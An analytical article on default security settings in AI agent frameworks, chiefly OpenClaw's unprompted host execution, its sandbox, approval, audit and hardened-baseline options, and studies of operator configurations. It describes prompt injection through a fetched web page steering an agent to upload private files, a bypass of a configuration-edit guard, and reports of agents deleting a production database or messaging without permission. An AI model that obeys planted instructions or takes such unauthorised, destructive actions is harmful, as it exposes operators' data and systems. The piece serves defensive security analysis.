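# Secure-by-default and configurable security in AI agent frameworks

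## What a default setting decides when an agent can run commands

An AI agent framework, or harness, is the software around a language model that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw are examples. A language model on its own only produces text, but when a framework passes some of that text to a command line, it can delete files, install programs or send mail from any account it can access. A framework's operator is the person who installs it, configures it and is responsible for what it does.

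Agent frameworks differ in how they run the commands a model writes. Under host execution, commands run directly on the operator's computer with the operator's own rights, so they can read any file the operator can. A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a command can reach, and the operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces the limit. Many frameworks support both, and the default setting determines which one operators get if they install the software and change nothing. A framework is secure by default when its protection is active before the operator configures anything. It has configurable security when the protection exists but the operator must switch it on or tighten it.

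### From a request to a shell command

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces an ordinary request through open-source agents like OpenClaw. A user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The message arrives at a gateway, which receives chat messages, web calls and timer events. The framework then combines the request with the stored conversation, the agent's long-term memory and descriptions of the available tools, and sends the resulting prompt to the model.

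The model only returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In this case, it might name the shell tool and a command that downloads a forecast. The framework parses that text, runs the command, appends the output to the same list of messages and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps, and the gateway then sends back the answer.

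A framework can intervene at several places on this path. At the gateway, it can restrict who may talk to the agent, for instance by pairing a device or keeping a list of allowed accounts. This keeps strangers from giving the agent instructions, but it doesn't protect against hostile text in a web page that the agent fetches for an authorized user. The framework can also restrict which tools exist. An agent without a shell tool cannot run shell commands, but it is also much less useful. In OpenClaw-style agents, the set of tools can grow after installation because add-on packages called skills may bring their own programs.

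Before running a command, the framework can show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse that one action. Its protection depends on how carefully the person reads it. A sandbox takes effect once the command is running. The operating system then refuses to open files outside the permitted folders, whatever the command is for. Egress rules limit the traffic that may leave the machine or sandbox. They matter most after another defence has failed, since a stolen password is of little use to an attacker until it gets out. Pirch and colleagues add that these rules must cover web requests, email, messaging and shell commands alike, or an attacker will use the channel left open.

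Written instructions to the model are weaker than any of these. An operator can put "never delete files outside this folder" in the agent's configuration text, and frameworks ship similar guidance. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies such guidance, and that later text in the conversation can override it.

### Where harmful commands come from

Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The loop just described makes this possible because each tool's output goes into the same list of messages as the user's request, and the model reads the list as one sequence of text. Suppose the weather page contains an instruction to upload the contents of a certain folder. The model may treat that instruction as part of its task and output a shell command to upload them. The framework receives this command in the same form as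 a legitimate one. If the agent saves the instruction to its long-term memory, the injection can influence later sessions too.

Pirch and colleagues conducted a case study of four agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. They do not expect models to resist manipulation reliably in the foreseeable future, so they treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email. On this view, the trust boundary, where a system stops assuming good intent and starts checking, belongs between the model and the tools. Many agents of this kind have no boundary there and instead place the model, tools, memory and file access in one zone of trust.

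An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It can misread a task, pick the wrong directory or guess at a command. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live production database. Citing Replit's blog, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) traces the deletion to a sandbox whose configuration gave the agent write access to production resources during development work. Its account of the incident mentions no attacker.

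A safeguard that catches a model's mistakes may not stop prompt injection. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in September 1975 that safeguards a user can deliberately bypass are useful against mistakes but have little value against another user's systematic attack. For example, a filter that recognises the usual command for deleting a directory may well catch a model's mistake, but an attacker who can steer the model can have it write a short script that deletes the directory without using that command.

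### Secure by default, as a principle and as a legal duty

The idea behind "secure by default" appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 article as fail-safe defaults, one of its eight principles: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. Access is denied by default, and the protection scheme lists the conditions under which it is allowed.

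Their argument rests on what happens when the designer makes a mistake, which is almost certain in a large system. If a list of permissions mistakenly omits something, the system refuses a legitimate request, somebody complains, and the error is found quickly. If a list of prohibitions omits something, the system allows what it should have refused, and in normal use nobody may notice. For an agent, the list of permissions might name the folders and internet addresses that a command may use, while the list of prohibitions might name commands that look dangerous. The same distinction applies when a protection is missing or cannot determine whether an action is safe. A framework fails closed if it then refuses the action, and fails open if it lets the action through.

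Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. It comes with a warning about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The "always allow" button on many approval prompts stores a result in this way. Protection should also be easy enough for people to apply routinely. The eight principles are meant as warnings rather than absolute rules.

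Massacci, of the University of Trento, raises a reasonable objection to the principle in a later reply, arguing that it tacitly assumes denying access is safe. That assumption held in 1975 because everyone took it for granted that the purpose of a system was to use stored information. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the same principle with a shop's emergency exit, where the safe default depends on direction because the door must keep outsiders out but let people inside leave in an emergency. Agents change things as well as read them, and a refusal halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than finishing the job or never starting it. This seems a good reason to set an agent's limits before it starts work, though it is a much weaker reason to start with no limits.

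The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes secure defaults a legal duty for products sold in the Union. Under Annex I, products with digital elements, which include software, must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", including "the possibility to reset the product to its original state". A manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The duty applies where relevant, based on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Annex II separately requires instructions for secure use, so providing good instructions does not appear to excuse an insecure default.

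The act applies in general from 11 December 2027, although its duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026. Its definitions do not cover what counts as a secure default configuration. Europe's standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that are meant to spell out the requirements of Annex I. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, calls these standards the most important missing piece of the law and reports a Commission draft that would give the drafters two more months. Until the standards exist, it is hard to tell whether running commands on the host behind an approval prompt would satisfy the requirement for a secure default configuration.

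The law is lighter on open-source software, which includes many agent frameworks. It covers software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include free software if the supplier uses it to make money from other services. It does not cover free software that its makers do not monetise. The European Union also created an intermediate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. A steward must document a cybersecurity policy that fosters secure development and the handling of vulnerabilities, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. The article on stewards does not require them to ship secure defaults. Whether a framework must have secure defaults therefore depends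 largely on who earns money from it, and very little on what its commands can do.

### What 21 production systems ship

A survey by Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They chose "widely used" platforms for coding, computer use and business work, and relied on official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports. Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the material, which also included 59 academic papers, and agreed on a scheme of five categories. One then coded the rest while the other made spot checks. The researchers did not test the systems, so the results describe what vendors document.

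Sixteen of the 21 systems offer scope configuration, which sets which tools, files, networks or environments the agent can touch. Fifteen offer runtime approval, and 14 offer policy specification, in which a person writes rules to constrain the agent. No production system offers the remaining two categories, which are labels that track how far data can be trusted and automatic checks of each action against the user's original request.

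The figure of 14 for policy specification may count policy layers rather than systems. The detailed table behind it lists 14 layers but only 11 different systems, because Claude Code appears three times and Cursor twice. Wang and colleagues also report that five of the 14 layers depend on the model's compliance, as with the plain-language file of project instructions that Claude Code reads. These layers count towards the total just as those that the operating system enforces do.

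The survey comes closest to discussing defaults in its coding of "default stance", which it defines as what a system does before a user configures anything.

| Default stance | Before the user configures anything | Examples given by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent may do anything; the user must lock it down | Aider; Copilot CLI in "YOLO" mode; Cursor in Auto-Run mode |
| Partial | Common actions go ahead; dangerous ones need approval | Claude Code; Cursor |
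| Closed | The system refuses actions until the user permits them | Codex; Gemini CLI; Copilot CLI |
| Tiered | Different layers start from different positions | OpenClaw; Amazon Bedrock |

These labels are approximate. Copilot CLI and Cursor each appear twice because YOLO and Auto-Run are modes that a user selects, so they aren't strictly defaults. Aider, a coding assistant with no sandbox, is therefore the only clear example of an open default. "Closed" is also relative, since Codex starts in a sandbox where it can write to the project folder. The tiered label fits OpenClaw poorly because OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host for one trusted operator.

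Wang and colleagues claim that open defaults are the source of every public incident in their material. They don't say how many incidents there were or how many people use each kind of system, so the claim cannot support a comparison of risk. Their example is the Replit deletion, which they elsewhere attribute to a badly configured sandbox. Their observation about drift is more useful, though it also comes from reading documentation rather than watching users. In most of the systems, permissions can widen during a session but not narrow, and a system that starts out closed becomes more open each time a user chooses "always allow".

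The main totals count every mechanism that a system ships, whether or not it is switched on. The table of security mechanisms in Pirch and colleagues has a similar limit, because its grade "partially implemented" covers both protections with gaps and protections that need extra configuration. Suppose one framework has a sandbox that is off until the operator edits a setting, and another has none. If the operator changes nothing, a harmful command runs on the host in both. But an operator who knows about the setting can confine the agent in the first framework within minutes, while in the second they have to find or build a sandbox elsewhere. A feature list distinguishes these two frameworks, but it treats the first the same as a framework whose sandbox is active from installation.

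## OpenClaw: commands run on the host for one trusted operator

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computer or server and talk to through chat applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its maintainers changed several defaults during 2026. As of 26 November 2026, they begin their list of the product's limits by saying that sandboxing and approval prompts for shell commands are both off by default.

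### One trust boundary around each gateway

OpenClaw's gateway receives messages and can run commands on other devices, called nodes, after the operator has paired them. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of 8 September 2026, each gateway has one trust boundary, which contains either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

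Because OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator, everyone who can message an agent can use its tools, and anyone who can edit OpenClaw's configuration folder counts as a trusted operator. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts, and can send those agents messages. A team can give its members named roles with different rights, but the maintainers describe these roles as guardrails for collaboration and don't claim that they isolate members from each other.

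The maintainers say the operator should first decide who can talk to the agent and then where the agent can act. They put access first because, in their experience, most failures happen when someone messages the agent and it does what they ask, without any sophisticated exploit. They rank the model last among the defences because they assume an attacker can manipulate it, and they want the damage to stay small when that happens.

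### How an ordinary command ends up on the host

To run a shell command, such as one that downloads a weather forecast, the model calls a tool named `exec`. The call may set the command's location to `sandbox`, `gateway` (the machine that runs the gateway), `node` or `auto`. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, as of 25 November 2026, a call that sets no location uses the host in OpenClaw's configuration, which is `auto` by default. `auto` selects the sandbox if one is running for the session and the gateway machine otherwise. On a fresh installation no sandbox is running, so the command runs on the gateway machine.

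The execution mode then determines whether the command needs anyone's approval.

| Mode | What happens to a shell command |
|---|---|
| `deny` | OpenClaw refuses it |
| `allowlist` | It runs if the operator's list permits it; otherwise OpenClaw refuses it without asking anyone |
| `ask` | It runs if the list permits it; otherwise a person decides |
| `auto` | It runs if the list permits it; otherwise a model reviews it and may pass the decision to a person |
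| `full` | It runs without a prompt |

The default is `full`, which appears in much of the documentation as `security="full"`, `ask="off"`. The `security` setting determines which commands may run, and `ask` determines when a person must approve one. The machine that executes the command also has its own approvals file. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that a command runs only if both layers allow it, but both do by default.

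If the call or the configuration explicitly names `sandbox` while sandboxing is off, OpenClaw rejects the command. When a sandbox is running under `auto`, OpenClaw also rejects calls that name `gateway` or `node`, so the model cannot leave the sandbox by requesting either one. A command can then run outside the sandbox only through elevated mode, which the operator must permit.

OpenClaw fails closed when an operator asks for a sandbox that isn't available. When the operator hasn't configured one, it treats the missing sandbox as normal and runs the command on the host. This is a sensible way to avoid false assurance, since nobody who has written `sandbox` into the configuration will unknowingly get host execution, but it doesn't protect people who leave the setting alone.

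These rules are fairly recent. An undated design document in OpenClaw's repository contains a plan for much stricter defaults, with the sandbox as the host and a policy of `deny` for commands on the gateway or a node. The February documentation for version 2026.2.25 lists `sandbox` as the default host, but sandboxing was already off by default, so commands meant for the sandbox ran directly on the host. By 17 April, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described execution without prompts as "now the default host behavior", and by 3 May an explicit request for a missing sandbox failed closed.

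OpenClaw made a minor default safer. The `askFallback` setting decides what happens when a command needs approval but OpenClaw cannot show anyone the prompt. In version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gave the default as `full`, which let the command run. By 8 July, it gave the default as `deny`. This only helps operators who have turned prompts on, because the standard policy does not prompt for approval.

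As of 9 July, a single OpenClaw command, `openclaw exec-policy preset`, changes both policy layers together. The `cautious` and `deny-all` presets are stricter, and `yolo` is permissive.

### What is closed from the start

Access to the agent is much tighter. According to OpenClaw's *Security* (12 October 2026), the gateway on an ordinary installation listens only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignore the message. In group chats, the agent responds only if the group is on an allowlist, and usually only when someone mentions it.

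According to an earlier OpenClaw guide, as of 3 May, the gateway requires authentication by default and refuses connections if the operator has configured no valid method. The setup program creates a secret token even for an installation that only local programs can reach. Pairing codes expire after an hour, and by default each channel holds at most three pending requests, so a stranger cannot fill the operator's queue.

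One exception is that OpenClaw's container images listen on an exposed address by default, and the maintainers tell operators to add authentication. Someone may well choose a container for extra isolation and get a more exposed gateway. Another exception is that a few workspace channels, such as ClickClack, accept anyone who belongs to the workspace.

The maintainers write that OpenClaw "ships with conservative defaults" and that an operator who keeps them is in good shape. The defaults are conservative about who can reach the agent, but they let its commands do anything that the gateway's user account can do.

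This split also explains how Wang and colleagues could code OpenClaw's default stance as tiered in their survey. The documents literally support that label, because access starts closed and command execution starts open. But the label doesn't show what matters most for host execution, which is that OpenClaw already ran host commands without prompts by mid-April, the month of the survey. A survey that coded each layer separately would have to classify OpenClaw's shell as open by default.

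### The hardened baseline, line by line

OpenClaw's maintainers publish a stricter starting configuration that operators can copy. As of 9 September 2026, the version in *Hardened baselines* contains these settings.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `gateway.mode: "local"` and `bind: "loopback"` | Only programs on the same machine can connect to the gateway |
| `gateway.auth`, mode `token` | Clients must present a long random secret |
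| `session.dmScope: "per-channel-peer"` | Each sender on each channel gets a separate conversation |
| `tools.profile: "messaging"` | The agent starts from a tool set for messaging |
| `tools.deny` | Removes the automation, runtime and file tools, and the tools that start other sessions or write to them |
| `tools.fs.workspaceOnly: true` | Keeps file tools inside the agent's working folder |
| `tools.exec`, with `security: "deny"` and `ask: "always"` | Refuses shell commands |
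| `tools.elevated.enabled: false` | Closes the route from the sandbox to the host |
| `tools.sessions.visibility: "agent"` | Limits the agent's session tools to its own sessions |
| `tools.agentToAgent.enabled: false` | Stops ordinary access from one agent to another |
| `channels.whatsapp`, with `dmPolicy: "pairing"` and `requireMention: true` | Makes unknown senders wait for approval, and makes the agent answer in groups only when somebody mentions it |

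The gateway and pairing lines mostly repeat what an ordinary installation already does. Separating conversations is a change for some operators, because as of May all direct messages went into one shared session by default, although the command-line setup program wrote the stricter value into new configurations. The two lines on sessions and access between agents were added after May.

Several of the tool settings overlap. The baseline removes the runtime tools and also denies shell execution, so `ask: "always"` has no commands to prompt for and `workspaceOnly` has no file tools to restrict. These two settings take effect once the operator re-enables tools. For example, an operator who loosens `security` but leaves `ask` unchanged still gets prompts.

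It also makes sense that the baseline removes file tools and the shell together. If an operator disables only OpenClaw's tools for writing and editing files, the agent can still write files by running shell commands through `exec`.

The baseline makes the agent safer by removing its shell access, but does not turn on the sandbox. Without the shell, the agent can no longer download a forecast into a spreadsheet. The maintainers suggest restoring tools selectively for trusted agents. If the operator restores the shell without changing where commands run, the agent's commands run on the host again.

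The same page offers a milder "secure baseline" that contains only the gateway and WhatsApp lines. It changes very little on an ordinary installation, and shell commands still run on the host without prompts. The maintainers advise adding a sandbox for safer execution, but an operator who copies only the "secure baseline" block could easily think it also secures the shell.

As of 26 November, the maintainers recommend a different recipe for organisations, in which every session runs in a sandbox, using either Docker or OpenShell, the sandbox in NVIDIA's NemoClaw distribution. The agent should have read-only access to its working folder unless it owns that folder, and people should have no rights until somebody assigns them a role. By default, sandboxed commands have no network access, or under OpenShell can reach only the destinations on a permitted list. These defaults apply only after the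 operator switches the sandbox on.

### The audit command and its automatic fix

The command `openclaw security audit` inspects an installation and reports risky settings. Without flags, it reads configuration and files. With `--deep`, it also tests the running gateway and scans plugin and skill code for suspicious patterns, reading up to 500 source files in each plugin or skill.

I think the most useful checks described in OpenClaw's *Security CLI* (23 November 2026) look for settings that don't do what the operator probably intended.

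The audit warns when the configuration contains Docker settings for a sandbox but sandboxing is off, and when the operator has disabled the file tools but left an unsandboxed shell enabled. It also warns about models of up to 300 billion parameters that have web tools and no sandbox, because the maintainers consider small models easier to manipulate.

The audit also checks for unprompted host execution. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, as of 24 November, rates this finding as a warning or critical, depending on the configuration. A separate check becomes critical if people in an open chat room can reach an agent that runs commands this way. Yet *Running the security audit* says that `security="full"` on its own is "not proof of a bug", because it is the maintainers' chosen default for trusted operators. An operator who reads that may reasonably ignore the warning. Operators can also suppress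 findings they have accepted, though the report still shows a notice that it has been filtered.

With `--fix`, the command repairs some problems itself. As of 23 November it does the following:

- It changes open group policies to allowlists. For WhatsApp, it can fill the new list from senders the operator has already allowed.
- It tightens the permissions on OpenClaw's configuration, credentials, session records and similar files, so that other users of the machine cannot read or change them.

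In May it also restored a setting that removes sensitive tool output from logs, but the November list of repairs no longer includes this.

In the catalogue of checks, the 15 findings marked as automatically fixable all concern file permissions. The fix does not disable tools, replace passwords or tokens, remove plugins, or change the gateway's address, authentication or network exposure. An operator who runs `openclaw security audit --fix` on a fresh installation therefore still has an agent that runs any command on the host without asking. The maintainers call the fix "intentionally narrow", with good reason, because an automatic change to tools or network settings could break an assistant that somebody relies on. However, the name `--fix` suggests more protection for the shell than the option provides.

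### The maintainers' case for the default

OpenClaw's maintainers call host execution without prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". In their trust model, the operator already has the right to run any command on the machine, and the gateway keeps strangers out. If every instruction comes from someone with that right, a prompt before each command slows the agent down without stopping anyone unauthorized.

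They also want one product to serve both a person with a laptop and a company team, with configuration as the only difference. There is no enterprise edition with better security. The defaults suit the person with the laptop, and a team has to harden its own installation. A careful single operator benefits by getting the same sandbox and controls as a company, free of charge. But people with the least security experience get the least protection unless they look for stronger settings.

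In *Safer Than YOLO*, OpenClaw's maintainers call unprompted execution useful for trusted automation but "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". Their alternative is `auto` mode, in which a model reviews commands that are not on the operator's list. The model can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it with a reason, or ask a person. If the model fails or takes too long, a person decides. The maintainers wrote that they were not changing the default yet but would consider switching more users to `auto` by default if it proved useful. On 25 November it was still optional.

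The trust model also determines which security reports the maintainers accept. They publish a list of findings that they usually close without action. It includes:

- prompt injection that does not get past a policy, authentication or sandbox control
- attacks that assume hostile users on one shared gateway
- an operator's ordinary access to session lists and chat histories
- the default access of agents to each other's sessions
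- missing web-security headers on a gateway that only the local machine can reach

As of March 2026, a security policy in OpenClaw's repository also excluded exposure to the public internet and reports that require write access to the configuration folder. The project had published 647 security advisories by 27 August, and without such a list nobody could tell a defect from a feature working as designed.

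Prompt injection does count as a vulnerability when it gets past a control that OpenClaw has placed between the model and the operator. OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes a high-severity flaw of this kind that the maintainers fixed in version 2026.4.23. The agent has a tool that can edit OpenClaw's configuration, and the tool's list of prohibited changes had gaps that let a manipulated model make dangerous ones. The maintainers replaced it with a short list of permitted changes, mainly to prompts and model settings, and the tool now refuses all others. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this change from exclusion to permission. The advisory also states that the model "is not a trusted principal". GitLab's advisory database lists a similar bypass with medium severity.

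### A trusted operator who reads untrusted pages

OpenClaw's default is hardest to justify when the operator is trustworthy but the material the agent reads is not. For example, an operator might ask for a weather page that contains a planted instruction to upload a folder of private documents. Pairing, tokens and the loopback address don't help, because the operator asked for the page. If the model obeys and calls `exec` with an upload command, the default `auto` setting selects the gateway machine and the default `full` setting lets the command run without a prompt.

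OpenClaw's maintainers warn in their May 2026 guide that prompt injection can happen even if only the operator can message the agent. In September they added that controls based on who sent a request do not sanitize the other text in the model's context. A quoted message from a stranger can therefore influence a turn that the owner started.

OpenClaw provides some protection against this by default. It wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted, and it strips character sequences that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn. These measures make an attack harder, but they depend on the model to treat the marked text as untrusted. The maintainers say the same about system prompt instructions, which they call soft guidance. For firm limits, they point to tool policy, approval prompts, sandboxing and channel allowlists. Of these, the channel allowlists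 are active by default, but they do not inspect web pages the operator requests.

The default shell also undermines the configuration guard that the maintainers repaired in April. The guard stops the model from making dangerous changes through the configuration tool, but a shell command on the gateway machine normally has the same file access as the gateway, so it could edit the configuration file directly. The maintainers acknowledge part of this in their notes on the audit, where they warn that inspecting the text of commands does not protect the configuration. They also say that a shell command that changes which findings the audit suppresses follows the ordinary approval policy. By default, that policy requires no approval, so an attacker who can steer the model has little reason to look for a flaw in the guarded tool.

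Network controls would not reliably stop the upload either. OpenClaw has an optional list of permitted destinations for commands on the host, but it covers only programs that send their traffic through OpenClaw's proxy. A program that opens its own connection is restricted only by whatever firewall or proxy the operator has set up. By default, agents with the messaging tool can also send messages across conversations and chat services, so stolen data could be sent that way too.

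A sandbox would limit the damage considerably. The upload command could not reach the internet under the sandbox's default network setting, and there would be nothing to upload if no private documents were mounted. However, a sandboxed agent may still have mail or chat tools that work outside the sandbox. The maintainers also recommend using a separate agent, with read-only tools or none, to read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. That should help, although the summary can carry over part of an attack.

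The maintainers' position is sound as a rule for sorting security reports. They have told operators that the model can run any command, so showing that a manipulated model runs a command reveals no new defect. The position is much less convincing as a reason for the default, because trusting the operator to run commands is no reason to trust a stranger's web page. The default suits someone whose agent reads only material they control, or who already runs OpenClaw inside a separate machine with nothing valuable on it. But many people install an assistant so that it will read their mail and browse the web, and the maintainers themselves advise those people to turn on protections that the default leaves off.

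## How OpenClaw installations are actually configured

OpenClaw's stricter settings protect only operators who turn them on. There seems to be no representative survey of operators. The evidence on how they configure OpenClaw comes from published configuration files, reported problems, and internet scans.

### Configuration files on GitHub

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub on 27 April 2026 for every publicly indexed copy of `openclaw.json`, OpenClaw's main configuration file. The search found 104 files in 88 repositories. Of these, 49 were templates, 36 were backups of configurations that had been run, 14 belonged to active deployments, and five were in another format. Removing duplicates and files that the study's program could not parse left 82.

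They then looked for settings that restrict shell commands, turn on the sandbox or require authentication at the gateway.

| Files | Number | Restrict shell commands | Turn on the sandbox | Set gateway authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 (80.6%) |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 (14.3%) |
| Community Docker templates | 7 | 1 (14.3%) | 0 | 6 (85.7%) |
| All parsed files | 82 | 3 (3.7%) | 0 | 51 (62.2%) |

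All 29 backups with gateway authentication left shell commands unrestricted and had no sandbox. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these operators had clearly paid attention to security but protected the wrong boundary. That conclusion is doubtful, because OpenClaw's setup program creates a gateway token by default, and many of the operators may have just accepted it. If so, the backups are even better evidence of how much defaults matter, since the operators kept both the secure default for the gateway and the insecure default for shell commands.

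The 12 active deployments without an authentication setting in `openclaw.json` may still have required authentication. According to OpenClaw's Docker guide, an operator can keep the gateway token in a separate `.env` file, which this search would not have found.

The zeros for the sandbox may be undercounts. Zhang and colleagues say they checked `tools.sandbox`, but OpenClaw documents the switch as `agents.defaults.sandbox`, or as an entry for an individual agent. If they searched only for `tools.sandbox`, they would have missed working sandboxes. The result for shell commands is more reliable because they checked `tools.exec.security`, the documented setting. They could still have missed operators who removed the shell through the general `tools.deny` list, or who restricted it in the separate approvals file on the machine that runs the commands.

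A configuration file also doesn't show where OpenClaw itself is running. Some operators run the whole program in a container or on a rented server with nothing else on it, so their agents' commands cannot reach the files on the operators' laptops, even though the configuration shows no sandbox.

Zhang and colleagues use the 36 backups to calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.7% for the share of operators who restrict shell commands. The same calculation for the 14 active deployments gives an upper limit of about 23%. Both figures assume a random sample, which public GitHub files are not. Careful operators may keep these files private because they can contain passwords and tokens, so the sample may make operators look more careless than they are. But people who store their settings on GitHub probably have more technical skill than the average user, which could bias the figures in the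 opposite direction. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

### Templates and the cost of tightening

Many people start from a template someone else wrote. Zhang and colleagues downloaded 393 templates for `SOUL.md`, the file that describes an agent's personality and rules in plain language, from the two largest community collections. They found that 177 (45%) contained some security instruction, such as a rule against logging API keys. They report in one passage that no template tells the agent to protect its own configuration files from changes requested by other agents, but elsewhere they say that "fewer than 5" have rules of this kind.

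Neither collection includes an `openclaw.json`, so these templates cannot turn on a sandbox or restrict the shell. Zhang and colleagues say that templates propagate insecure defaults, but it would be more exact to say that templates leave them in place, since nobody would expect a sandbox setting in a personality file. But a newcomer who downloads a template with a list of security rules could easily think the rules limit what the agent can do, when they work only if the model follows them.

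Some operators try the stricter settings and run into trouble. Zhang and colleagues collected 14 GitHub issues, filed between February and April 2026, about failures in OpenClaw's approval system. In one, a user chose "always allow" for `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the current user's name. OpenClaw responded by adding the shell program `/bin/zsh` to the list of permitted commands, which also allowed other commands. Another operator spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and downgraded.

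Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that friction makes people give up on security. That's plausible, but the operator who downgraded is their only example of someone giving up because of the time it took, and people mostly file issues when something has gone wrong. Operators who never opened the settings would also have the same configuration files.

### What users report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studies security problems that OpenClaw's users and developers describe in public. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July 2026, and 358 security-labeled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two language models screened the posts, and the researchers reviewed the 1,218 that both flagged. They kept 162 posts and 180 GitHub issues that described a concrete concern.

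They then assigned each report one or more labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Two annotators worked independently and a third person settled disagreements. The two annotators agreed exactly on 96.6% of all the items they coded. The 342 reports received 521 labels in total.

Access failures were the largest group, with 184 labels (35.3%). This group covers gateways that strangers can reach, weak authentication, permissive defaults and agents that exceed their permissions. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, then found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4% of labels, injection 16.7%, and unsafe execution, which includes malicious add-ons, 11.7%.

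The 35.3% is a share of labels, not the share of users who had an access failure. A single post can receive several labels, such as one that described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and a lack of logs. Some posts pass on warnings instead of describing the writer's own experience. The remark quoted in the paper's title, about a malicious email, describes something that could happen, and another post repeats a claim about 900 exposed gateways.

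The sample may be missing many relevant posts. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no relevant ones, but up to about 1.5% of rejected posts could still be relevant. Roughly 24,000 posts were left out, so more than 300 relevant ones could be missing, compared with the 162 in the sample. The researchers describe their counts as lower bounds and do not claim to measure how common each problem is.

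The access group mixes several causes, which is a bigger problem for assessing OpenClaw's defaults. An access label can apply to a gateway that the operator opened, a default that permits too much, or a bug that skips a permission check. The study shows that people worry most about who or what can use the agent's powers, but it does not show how much of the trouble comes from the defaults.

The comments under these posts contained 543 pieces of practical advice. Of these, 27% were about limiting what the agent can access, 17% about isolating it in a container or virtual machine, and 10% about human approval. Akhond and colleagues think this advice recurs because users have to make up for missing or weak safeguards, and they recommend building the protections in as defaults. OpenClaw already has most of these controls in some form, so much of the advice amounts to turning them on.

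### How many gateways the internet can reach

Several groups have counted OpenClaw gateways that anyone on the internet can contact. The earliest detailed counts are in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) and SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, all from companies that scan the internet for exposed systems.

Much larger numbers followed. Claw Times relays a VentureBeat interview in which Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up the current figure during the RSAC 2026 conference. A public "watchboard" also lists exposed installations. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* reports its total, and fanweixiao's summary, *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, reports a higher one. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a much lower count.

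| Date | Count | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | Censys | Web pages with the title "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" |
| 3 February 2026 (published) | About 17,500 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Pages with either of those titles or "OpenClaw Control" |
| February 2026 | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Matches for OpenClaw's browser icon |
| RSAC 2026 | Almost 500,000 | Claw Times | A live Censys search by Maor |
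| 31 March 2026 | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Hosts that answered a Censys probe that day and matched OpenClaw's fingerprint |
| Undated | 250,586 | AI Insight Log | Entries on the watchboard |
| Undated | 605,904 | fanweixiao | Entries on the watchboard |

The early counts from Censys and SecurityScorecard are closer than they look. OpenClaw changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw within a week, and Censys searched only for the two older names. SecurityScorecard also searched by page title and found 24,034 instances, close to the Censys figure. Its higher count of 40,214 came from matching the icon, and only 23,505 of those matches showed an active control panel.

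Some figures on SecurityScorecard's page are hard to reconcile. The company narrowed more than 40,000 icon matches to 4,574 unique internet addresses whose network it could identify, but the page's summary gives 42,900 unique addresses. The summary also links 53,300 exposed instances to earlier breaches, which is more than the total number of addresses. The company updates its figures every 15 minutes, so the page may mix results from different times, and an address can host more than one instance.

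The gap between Maor's half a million and CyberDesserts' 63,070 is much too large for the name changes to explain. Both figures come from Censys data, so the searches probably used different definitions of an instance. The lower number is better supported because it counts hosts that matched the application and responded on a stated day. The watchboard describes its list as active instances, but it records an "activity state" for each entry, so it may also keep entries for installations that have gone offline. The watchboard also promotes a commercial service for running agents securely.

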